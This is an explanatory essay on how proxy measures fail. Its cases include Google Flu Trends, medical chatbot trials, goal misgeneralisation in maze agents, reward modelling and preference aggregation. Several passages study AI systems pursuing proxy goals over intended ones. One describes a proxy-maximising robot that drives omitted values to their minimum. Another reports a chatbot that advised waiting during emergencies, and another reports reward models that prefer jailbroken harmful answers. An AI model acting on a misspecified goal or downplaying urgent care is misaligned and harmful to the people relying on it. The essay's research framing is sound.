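Google Flu Trends used Google searches to predict the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a figure that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes about two weeks late. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

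Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, showed that this was part of a longer run of errors, with Google's estimate too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. A common explanation was that news coverage had frightened healthy people into searching for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted this, because a scare in one winter can't explain two years of overestimates, and earlier scares about bird flu and swine flu hadn't caused similar ones.

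"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that changes to the search engine were a more likely cause of the errors in Google's flu estimate. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could produce more flu-related searches for the same amount of flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, tracked the errors closely. Google made the changes to serve its users and sell advertising, and there was no sign that anybody was manipulating the flu estimate.

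But the model had problems before any of this. Its developers had picked, from 50 million search terms, the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by coincidence or because they follow the seasons. The developers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. The original version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't arrive in winter. Lazer and colleagues call it "part flu detector, part winter detector". This part of the failure does involve selection, since the developers used fit to past data as a proxy for future accuracy and kept the terms that scored best.

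Lazer and colleagues don't divide the error between the two causes, and their evidence about the search engine is indirect. Google never published the 45 terms it used, so they had to look for related terms with a public tool, which returned none of the example terms Google had released. The timing helps a little to separate the causes. A 2010 study found that the system was not much better than a simple projection from old CDC figures. By 2013 it was clearly worse. Changes to the search engine could explain the decline, but not the earlier weakness. Google could have tested this by withholding the new suggestions from a random sample of users and comparing their searches with everyone else's.

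The remedy didn't depend on which cause was responsible. Google's average error was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a projection from old CDC figures and 0.232 for a model that combined the two and used Google's recent errors. The combined model's error was a quarter lower than the CDC projection's, so the searches still contained useful information. One week's error predicted the next week's well, so regular recalibration against the CDC figures would have removed much of it.

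### The Lucas critique

A change in policy can also change how people behave. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the policy to be.

Suppose households have spent 30 cents of every dollar they received in one-off tax rebates. A government makes the rebate permanent and forecasts the same 30 cents, but households spend 80 because they now expect the money every year. The old relationship between extra income and extra spending no longer holds, although no household was trying to change any statistic. Reweighting the old data won't help, since they contain no permanent rebates. The government can observe spending under the new policy, or it can model how households plan, which works only if the model is right.

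### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

A language model's score on medical questions is a proxy for how well it would help a patient. Even if the questions have construct validity, the test conditions differ from those of real use. An exam question includes the relevant facts, whereas a patient has to choose which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study that measured how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions worth considering. Then 1,298 UK adults each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were at home with those symptoms.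 The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

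The transcripts help show where information was lost. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, 26 points less than when they worked alone. The figure for users' final answers was at least another 34 points lower. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with only part of the necessary information, and 7 of those users added more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, so users were only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than someone choosing at random.

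Incomplete messages are a change in the mix of cases, and a benchmark that included some could give them more weight. But no exam question includes a patient deciding which suggestion to believe, so reweighting exam questions can't measure how often patients choose wrongly. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions for which fewer than 20 per cent of users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they didn't find the same scenarios easy as people did.

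The study ran from August to October 2024, so its models are more than two years old. Newer models know more medicine, but gaps in the models' medical knowledge weren't what held these users back. One of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health responded to more than half of the emergencies by advising a wait of 24 to 48 hours for an assessment. When friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

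The same paper argues that benchmarks start too late, after somebody has turned a patient's worries into a well-formed case. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects unsafe plans. That would bring the test closer to real use, but the simulated patients did poorly, which suggests that it would still need checking against real people. A trial in China, registered as *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, tests real people by randomly assigning them to DeepSeek or a search engine.

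### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI agent by rewarding it for doing what they want. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent remains capable in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one they rewarded. For example, a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to run to that corner instead. The reward was correct, but in the training mazes, running to the corner nearly always led to the cheese.

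*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account in which each situation is called a level and each complete way of behaving is called a policy. "Reach the cheese" is the true goal and "reach the corner" is a proxy goal.

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is one example.
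- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns at least C less true reward than the best possible policy (strictly, more than C less).

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to 0, and it does the most harm when β is close to 1.

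Suppose reward runs from 0 to 1, and training stops at any policy within a tolerance of 0.02 of the best average reward. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If 90 per cent of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same mouse can fall more than 0.45 short of the best average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever α is no larger than the tolerance. They don't prove that training will find it. Whether it does depends on what the agent learns most easily.

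The remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can increase regret by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

In theory this solves the problem. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has zero regret. A policy within 0.02 of that ideal has an average regret of at most 0.02 on the worst possible mix of levels, and therefore on any mix in deployment.

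The experiments used three kinds of maze. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and in the third the mouse collected keys to open chests. The third kind had many chests and few keys in training but the reverse in deployment, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting too many. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes misgeneralised in the corner and chest tasks until about 10 per cent of training mazes were distinguishing, but in the dish task 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. With regret-based training, 1 per cent was also enough in the corner task. Its most advanced version, which could edit mazes and knew the best achievable reward in each, succeeded in all three tasks even when only one training maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

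In practice nobody knows the best achievable reward, so a realistic version has to estimate it from the highest reward the agent has earned in that level. In the chest task this estimate was too low, because chests are rare in the distinguishing mazes and the agent seldom earned a high reward there by chance. Its regret therefore looked smaller than it was, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

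In these experiments, the reward for a given behaviour in a given maze never changes. Only the mix of cases changes, and the adversary reweights it towards the rare ones. The method therefore fails in the same situations as other forms of reweighting. When training contained no distinguishing mazes, regret-based methods worked only if the edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the unusual levels, where designers are more likely to have made mistakes.

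### Shifts that training causes

The maze agents faced a new mix of levels because somebody put them in new mazes. Training itself can also change the mix of cases a proxy is applied to. A reward model is typically trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers from an early version of the language model. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like the ones people compared.

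Optimising the proxy causes this shift, so it counts towards the optimisation term, G₂ − G₁. If the reward model has also become less accurate on the original model's answers to today's prompts, something outside training has changed too.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the shift as a change in the mix of answers. They assume that people's preferences between any two given answers stay the same, and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons with importance weights. For a comparison between answers a and b, the weight is:

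w = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

Here π is the probability that the current or original language model gives that answer to the prompt. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to give one answer in a comparison and twice as likely to give the other, the comparison gets a weight of six. A reward model that can't be accurate about everything then becomes more accurate about the answers the language model now gives, without anyone collecting new judgements.

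The reward model was retrained after every 100,000 training samples. On a task of summarising posts, a small language model beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9 per cent for standard training. The gain on a chatbot task was smaller, about 3 percentage points. A larger reward model judged both tasks. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge of the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. Both judges were models, so the results show closer agreement with model judgements and are weaker evidence about what people prefer.

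It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the weights, because Ackermann and colleagues changed the training penalty too. The standard penalty limits how far the model moves from the original, while theirs limits how far it moves from the latest version. In a single test, changing the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, about two-thirds of the way to the full method's 71.7. The weights were also nearly equal. Raw importance weights can be so unequal that a few comparisons dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014.

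Weights also can't supply judgements about answers that nobody compared. In Wahi's five-output example, a sample of 100 original outputs would probably not contain output e, the rare one that optimisation against Proxy A favours. If e is missing, no weights could reveal that it is bad. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the weights can always be defined, but many answers are far too rare to appear in any sample. Developers then need fresh judgements of the current model's answers, like the ones Ye and Benton collected every 50 training steps.

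### Fresh observations and recalibration

Observing the target again is the only remedy that works for all three kinds of change, and a small sample is often enough. If individual pupils' gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, examining 25 pupils at random gives the average gap to within about 2 points (one standard error). That is enough to detect the 6-point fall in the school example, but not a 2-point fall. How often to repeat the check depends on how quickly conditions change. An annual check might be enough for a school but too infrequent for Google's search engine, which had 86 announced changes in two months of 2012.

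The sample has to include cases that the proxy would rule out. In the earlier example, the medical test mostly misses a new strain. If doctors followed up only the people who tested positive, as they often do, they would find that 64 per cent of positive results were correct, twice what the screening calculation predicts. The test would look better than expected even though it misses 82 per cent of sick people. Following up some of the people who tested negative would expose the problem at once, because nearly half of them are sick.

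Once fresh observations exist, recalibration takes little work, but it can fail in two ways. A single correction for everybody may be right on average but wrong for each group. If the school adds 1 point to every score this year, the average gap disappears, but the scores of children who learned arithmetic in another language are still 14 points too low, and the other children's are 6 points too high. And if conditions keep changing, each correction will be out of date by the time anyone uses it, unless observations of the target arrive as regularly as the CDC's flu figures do.

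Recalibration also can't make a reading more informative. When 5 per cent of people are sick, the health service can accurately relabel a positive result as a 32 per cent chance of illness. But if the treatment is risky enough that doctors want to be at least 50 per cent sure before giving it, the test alone can no longer justify treating anyone. A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would help, because 81 per cent of the people who tested positive on both would be sick.

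## Finding what the proxy cannot record

The health service's screening test is a lossy proxy. When 5 per cent of the population was sick, 45 of every 140 people who tested positive were sick and 95 were healthy, and no relabelling of the results could separate the two groups. Nearly every proxy is somewhat lossy, so it helps to know how much of the error comes from loss and whether another measure would have avoided it.

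### Splitting the error

Write m(U) for the average target among cases with reading U, which is the label that recalibration would assign. The error on any case is then the sum of two differences:

V − U = (V − m(U)) + (m(U) − U)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all cases gives:

E[(V − U)²] = E[(m(U) − U)²] + E[Var(V | U)]

Here E is the average over cases, and Var(V | U) is the variance of the target among cases with the same reading. Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(V − m(U))(m(U) − U), which averages to zero because, among cases with the same reading, m(U) − U is constant and m(U) is the average of V, so the differences V − m(U) average to zero.

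Relabelling removes the miscalibration term, E[(m(U) − U)²]. The error that remains after the best possible relabelling is E[Var(V | U)].

Suppose two pupils score 70 on the arithmetic test, and one knows 50 per cent of the syllabus and the other 70 per cent. Two others score 90 and know 75 and 95 per cent. If each score is read as the percentage known, the mean squared error is 162.5. Relabelling 70 as 60 and 90 as 85 removes 62.5 of it. The other 100 remains because each pupil's knowledge still differs from the new label by 10 points.

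In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of split to Sanders's 1963 work on forecasting. They estimate the two parts by fitting a relabelling and measuring how far the error falls. The relabelling should come from one set of cases and the error from another. Otherwise, if every pupil has a different score, a school could label each score with that pupil's own knowledge and find no loss.

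Relabelling can't reduce the remaining error, but it can increase it, as *CalArena* (2026) notes. If the school replaced both 70 and 90 with "pass", the best label for a pass would be 72.5, and the remaining error would rise from 100 to 256.

### Poor choice or unavoidable loss

To tell whether it chose badly, the school has to compare its remaining error of 100 with the remaining error of the best alternative it could afford. If that alternative was to add a short interview, which would have reduced the error to 60, then 40 of the 100 comes from a poor choice and 60 is loss. This is only a working definition, and the split depends on the budget. A school that could afford to examine every pupil at length would have to attribute almost all of the 100 to a poor choice.

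*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example of a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. Half of the cases have a 90 per cent chance of an event and half have a 10 per cent chance, but the forecaster gives every case 50 per cent. The mean squared error is 0.25. Distinguishing the two groups would remove 0.16, and the other 0.09 would remain because the outcome of each case would still be uncertain. If the forecaster's records show which group each case belongs to, the 0.16 comes from a poor choice of forecast.

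Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the 0.09 irreducible only relative to what the forecaster observes, since richer records might reduce it. When the best possible forecast is unknown, they suggest using a strong model trained on all the recorded features instead. A weak model would make some of the loss from the poor choice look unavoidable.

If the school's long examinations have an error variance of 30, and their errors are unrelated to the test, then examiners' error accounts for 30 of the school's remaining error of 100.

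### A missing feature

Suppose arithmetic has two parts, calculation (X) and word problems (Y), and the target is their sum, V = X + Y. Each part has a variance of 1, and the test covers only calculation, so U = X. If the two parts have correlation ρ and follow normal distributions, the target's variance is 2 + 2ρ, and its variance among pupils with the same reading is 1 − ρ². The share of the target's variance that the proxy loses is therefore:

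(1 − ρ²) / (2 + 2ρ) = (1 − ρ) / 2

| Correlation between the two parts | Variance of the target | Variance left at each reading | Share lost | Correlation of proxy with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.50 |

The test contains no word problems in any of the three rows. It looks excellent in the top row because pupils who calculate well usually handle word problems well too. If a new textbook drills only calculation and the correlation between the two skills drops to zero, the test fails to capture half of the variance.

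That drop is a change of regime, but recalibration removes only part of the resulting error. The correct label for a reading X used to be 1.8X and is now X. Keeping the old labels gives a mean squared error of 1.64. Switching to the new ones lowers it to 1, which is still nearly three times the 0.36 before the change.

A high correlation in the reference conditions does not rule out this problem. The school could check for it by listing the parts of the target and looking for pupils who are good at one part and bad at another. When the correlation is 0.8, there are few such pupils, so the school has to seek them out.

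### Three kinds of proxy

The calculation test responds to only some of the features that matter, so it is what the philosopher Sven Neth calls a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Neth describes two other kinds. One uses all the right features but combines them in a simpler formula, such as an unweighted sum when some features matter more than others. The other uses a different feature, chosen because it correlates with the target.

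Each kind can be lossy. If the target is 3X + Y and the proxy is X + Y, with the features uncorrelated and equal in variance, the proxy loses 20 per cent of the target's variance. A pupil with X = 2 and Y = 0 gets the same reading as one with X = 0 and Y = 2, but their targets are 6 and 2. Anyone who still has X and Y separately can correct the weights, so in that case the proxy was just a poor choice. If only the total survives, the two pupils can no longer be told apart. A proxy that measures a correlated feature instead loses 36 per cent of the variance if its correlation with the target is 0.8.

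*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) similarly sorts faulty rewards for AI agents into those that use the wrong weights, those that capture the same concept in a different way, and those that measure over too narrow a domain.

### When an omission does harm

Neth points out that proxies by definition leave out aspects of what people value, and that they also let people make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. An omission alone therefore doesn't show that using a proxy is a mistake.

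In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) look for conditions under which omissions do cause harm. In their model, people want more of several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. For example, a company might rank online content by advertising revenue and engagement quality, leaving out content diversity and community well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase one in the proxy.

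They concede that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". A stronger theorem guarantees that people end up arbitrarily badly off if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total value of about 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if the world started with 3 of each, but a rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful one. Compactness also fails whenever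 there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a robot could still do harm in such a world.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. It holds when the world starts with 3 of each but not with 2 of each. This test seems more practical, because people can ask whether losing a feature entirely would be worse than the present, whatever they gained elsewhere. But the result concerns complete maximisation in the long run, so it doesn't show that a subset proxy does harm when people use it lightly.

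The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different concern, value capture, in which a simplified metric replaces a complex value. According to Neth, Nguyen argues that the metric distorts the value itself. If a university department comes to think of research success as its publication count, then on this view something has gone wrong even before the papers get worse. The concern matters because correcting an omission requires somebody who still remembers what the proxy leaves out. Neth partly agrees, and suggests that the harm from maximising proxies may explain why value capture is often bad.

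### How many bits a proxy reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about people's preferences a proxy reward must contain to be safe. It assumes a highly capable AI agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever plan scores best on a fixed proxy.

In the simplest version, only a small share of possible outcomes are safe, and the agent can bring about only a few of all the possible outcomes. The designer doesn't know in advance which ones. The proxy therefore has to pick out safe outcomes for many different sets of options. The minimum is:

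bits ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the required rate of safe outcomes exceeds the rate among arbitrary outcomes. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent must reach a safe one at least 90 per cent of the time, D is 8.5 bits. If a is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte.

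A megabyte is easy to supply, so how worrying the result is depends on quantities nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent maintaining a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward, but the groups remain independent. Real preferences have more structure, which could reduce the number of bits.

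The assumption of a capable maximiser matters just as much. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a few bits of information can be better than none if the designer limits how strongly the agent optimises. A proxy that would be dangerous under strong optimisation because it carries little information can therefore still be useful when optimisation is weak.

### Why more of the same data does not help

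Suppose the knowledge of pupils who score 70 has a standard deviation of 10 points. Examining 10,000 of them gives their average to within 0.1 points, but the next pupil who scores 70 will still typically differ from that average by 10 points. Examining more pupils helps the school choose the label m(U), but the school still can't tell apart pupils who share a label.

Measuring the same pupil repeatedly helps if the loss comes from random noise. If the target and the noise each have a variance of 1, the target's remaining variance is 0.5 after one reading and 0.1 after averaging nine independent readings. Repetition doesn't help if the proxy omits something, since nine perfect readings of calculation give no more information about word problems than one. Retesting some pupils can therefore show how much of the loss comes from noise.

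### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

AI developers sometimes infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about the reward function even with unlimited data. If two reward functions produce the same data, that data can't distinguish them, just as a test score can't distinguish two pupils who both received it.

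A driver chooses between a main road, worth 3, and a shortcut with a gate that is open half the time. Under one reward function, the shortcut is worth 4 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut. Under another, it is worth 2 either way. The shortcut's average worth is 2 under both, so a driver who goes by averages will behave identically, and recorded trips cannot be used to tell the two functions apart, however many there are.

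This doesn't matter while the gate is open half the time, since the main road is better under both functions. But if somebody props the gate open, the shortcut is worth 4 under one function and 2 under the other, and a robot that learned the wrong function will take the wrong road. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, data of this kind place essentially no limit on the learned reward. The result requires rewards that can depend on what happens after an action, as they do here.

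Asking people to compare an open-gate trip with a shut-gate trip would separate the two functions, but comparisons can miss other things. If people always choose the better trip, their answers show the order of the trips but not how much better one is. Values of 4, 3 and 0 for the open gate, the main road and the shut gate give the same order as 10, 3 and 0. Yet the shortcut is worth 2 on average with the first set and 5 with the second, so it is better than the main road only with the second. Inconsistent answers can reveal more, because people waver more when two options are close in value, but using them requires an accurate model of people's mistakes.

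Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided each distinguishes between some possibilities that the other can't.

### Preferences from people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from the merged judgements of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps school pupils apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Most come from richer families and would rather see something else.

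Suppose seeing the information makes each of the richer 80 per cent worse off by 1 point and each of the others better off by 10. The average benefit is +1.2. If the others gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4. In both cases, 80 per cent of users vote against the information, although the averages have opposite signs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons, merged across people, can't always recover the average benefit of each answer. Standard training ranks answers by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, which matches a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking agrees with a ranking by average benefit if people's differences follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

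Whether this is a loss depends on the target. If the company wants to give most users what they prefer, the votes provide the information it needs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses whether the goal should be an average, a subgroup's preferences, each person's own preferences, or some compromise that is robust to disagreement, which is a question that more comparisons won't answer.

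A reward model can at least learn where the judgements conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. They used a dataset in which people had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The answers accounted for 89 per cent of the estimated variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent when the researchers merged the two sets of judgements without labels. The drop suggested that something missing from the data had influenced the judgements.

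They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of that answer's range of scores did so 13 per cent of the time. It judged helpfulness with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

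*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on merged preferences can't distinguish agreement from an even split. The problem is clearest when two answers get equal scores, because everyone may be indifferent or two groups may have strong, opposite preferences.

Disagreement isn't always a sign of loss, however. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which it reflects mistakes as well as ambiguous wording or different values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, had only three judgements per post, too few to tell real disagreement from noise. When two people call a post hateful and one doesn't, the third may have a different standard or may have misread the post.

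### Adding a measure

The most direct remedy is to measure what the proxy leaves out, and even a poor measure can help. In the arithmetic example with uncorrelated parts, suppose the school adds a rough test of word problems whose noise has the same variance as the skill it measures. The share of variance lost falls from a half to a quarter, a reduction the school could not achieve by adding more calculation questions.

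For merged preferences, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose. It uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences usually produce faster choices. In the Pell Grant example, students who stood to gain 10 points would tend to answer faster than students who stood to gain 2, though both would vote the same way. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together recover the average preference as the data grow, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice.

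In simulations, the error from choices alone levelled off above zero as more choices were added, while the error of the new method kept falling. A second test compared the two methods on real choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the new method's estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the average of the individuals' estimated preferences, where 1 is perfect. Choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain was small, and the test didn't involve judgements of language models. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If low-income students were more careful, the method could treat their slow answers as a sign of weak preferences.

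Neth warns that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody knows how to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The robot could leave unchanged any feature the proxy omits, or people could update the proxy as the robot works. Neth replies that it is hard to keep a feature constant if nobody can measure it, and that their method of updating the proxy also requires measuring the true value.

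### Keeping a human judgement or limiting the decision

Where no measure is available, a person can judge what the proxy leaves out, but only if they know something it doesn't record. The school can check this by comparing pupils with the same score. If those whom the teacher rates higher also know more, the teacher's judgement adds information. Otherwise, asking the teacher only slows the decision. Neth suggests a less demanding role, in which people pursue a proxy until they notice things getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. But the effects of pursuing the proxy may be delayed, and any decline people notice may have other causes.

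The remaining option is to limit the decisions made using the proxy. Suppose a school gives extra lessons to pupils who know less than 60 per cent of the syllabus, and that knowledge among pupils with the same relabelled score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 2 per cent of pupils labelled 80 need the lessons, so the school can rely on the score for them. Among pupils labelled 62, 42 per cent need the lessons, so the school should examine them individually. The school can rely much more on the average for a year group of 200, because the individual errors largely cancel and leave an uncertainty of about 0.7 points.

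## Testing a proxy when the target cannot be observed

The school could check its scores by examining some pupils at length, but often no such check is available. Twenty-year survival takes twenty years to observe, an expert may need days to assess one research plan, and a language model may give an answer that no rater can check. Sometimes the only record of the target is somebody's judgement, which is itself a proxy. Several methods can still help, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing evidence.

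### A small, expensive sample

If experts can assess a few cases, developers can treat those assessments as correct and use them to adjust the proxy's results on the rest. Suppose a language model grades 1,000 answers and passes 70 per cent of them. Experts check a random 100 and find that the model wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 4. Its pass rate in the sample was therefore 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 58 per cent, with a standard error of about 4 points. Using the experts' 100 grades alone would give a standard error of about 5 points, so a grader this inaccurate adds little. A grader that made only 5 mistakes in 100 would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

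Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend a more general version. For each case, m is the predicted target, Y is the expert's finding, φ is the chance of choosing that case for checking, and R is 1 if an expert checks it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average, over all cases, of:

m + (R / φ)(Y − m)

Dividing by φ lets experts check some kinds of case more often than others. If they check half of the long answers and a tenth of the short ones, each correction to a long answer counts twice and each to a short one ten times. Even if the predictions are poor, the estimate is right on average, provided that the experts are right, the cases are selected at random with known probabilities, and no prediction uses the expert's finding on the same case.

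That last assumption can fail badly. In nutrition research, *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "alloyed gold standard" for the best practical reference when it has errors of its own. For example, researchers often check a questionnaire about usual diet against interviews about what people ate the day before.

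Kipnis, Subar and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of dietary measurement error*, tested the practice of checking a diet questionnaire against interviews. They used chemical markers to measure how much energy and protein 484 volunteers had consumed. Errors in measuring diet usually make its link with disease look weaker. With the questionnaire, a true relative risk of 2 for protein adjusted for energy intake would look like about 1.3. Researchers who used the interviews as their standard could underestimate this weakening by up to 60 per cent, because people who under-report on a questionnaire may also under-report in an interview, and their shared error then looks like agreement.

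### Training on one proxy and testing on others

Researchers without a trustworthy sample may still have several imperfect measures. Guerdan and colleagues describe outcome cross-validation, which involves training a model to predict one proxy and testing its predictions against others that specialists consider reasonable. A child-protection agency might train on placement in care and test on confirmed abuse, new reports and hospital admissions. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly tested their cost model on illness.

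Good results on other proxies support a proxy only if those proxies go wrong for different reasons. Placement, confirmed abuse and new reports all depend on somebody reporting the family, so a model that mainly predicts who gets reported could do well on all of them. Hospital admissions depend less on reports and would be a more informative test. Poor results are harder to interpret, because either proxy could be inaccurate.

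### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers can also ask how large an error would have to be to change their conclusion. In the earlier example of two districts, police arrested 20 per cent of released people in one and 10 per cent in the other. Suppose police catch a share q₁ of reoffenders in the first district and q₂ in the second, and arrest nobody else. The true rates of reoffending are then 20/q₁ and 10/q₂ per cent, so reoffending is more common in the first district only if q₂ is more than half of q₁. A court can use this result without knowing either share exactly, but it needs some reason from outside the arrest data to believe that q₂ is more than half of q₁.

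Fogliato and colleagues studied how much error in recorded outcomes a finding about fairness can withstand. Guerdan and colleagues, who cite this work, would like future methods to vary several sources of bias together. A finding might hold when a method accounts for either missed arrests or selective release alone, but fail when it accounts for both.

When part of the data cannot be checked, this kind of reasoning gives a range. Ameur and colleagues describe an AI agent whose work a second model, the judge, marks as success or failure. Researchers know the judge's error rates for 80 per cent of the agent's attempts, and successes among those make up 44.5 per cent of all attempts. They know nothing about the other 20 per cent, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 44.5 per cent, if all of those attempts failed, to 64.5 per cent, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5 per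 cent. Extrapolating from short attempts gave 43.1 per cent, which is below the range.

### Synthetic tests

Researchers can also simulate cases with known target values, add errors of a chosen kind, and check whether a method recovers those values.

Ameur and colleagues used a partly simulated test to examine a common shortcut, which is to estimate once how often a judge recognises successes and failures, then use those two rates to correct every agent's score. The judge's accuracy depended on what the agents did, and the four agents in the test behaved differently. The shortcut produced an average error of up to 24.5 points for one agent, and in 250 attempts the shortcut never ranked all four correctly. With random expert checks, the average error stayed below 0.3 points.

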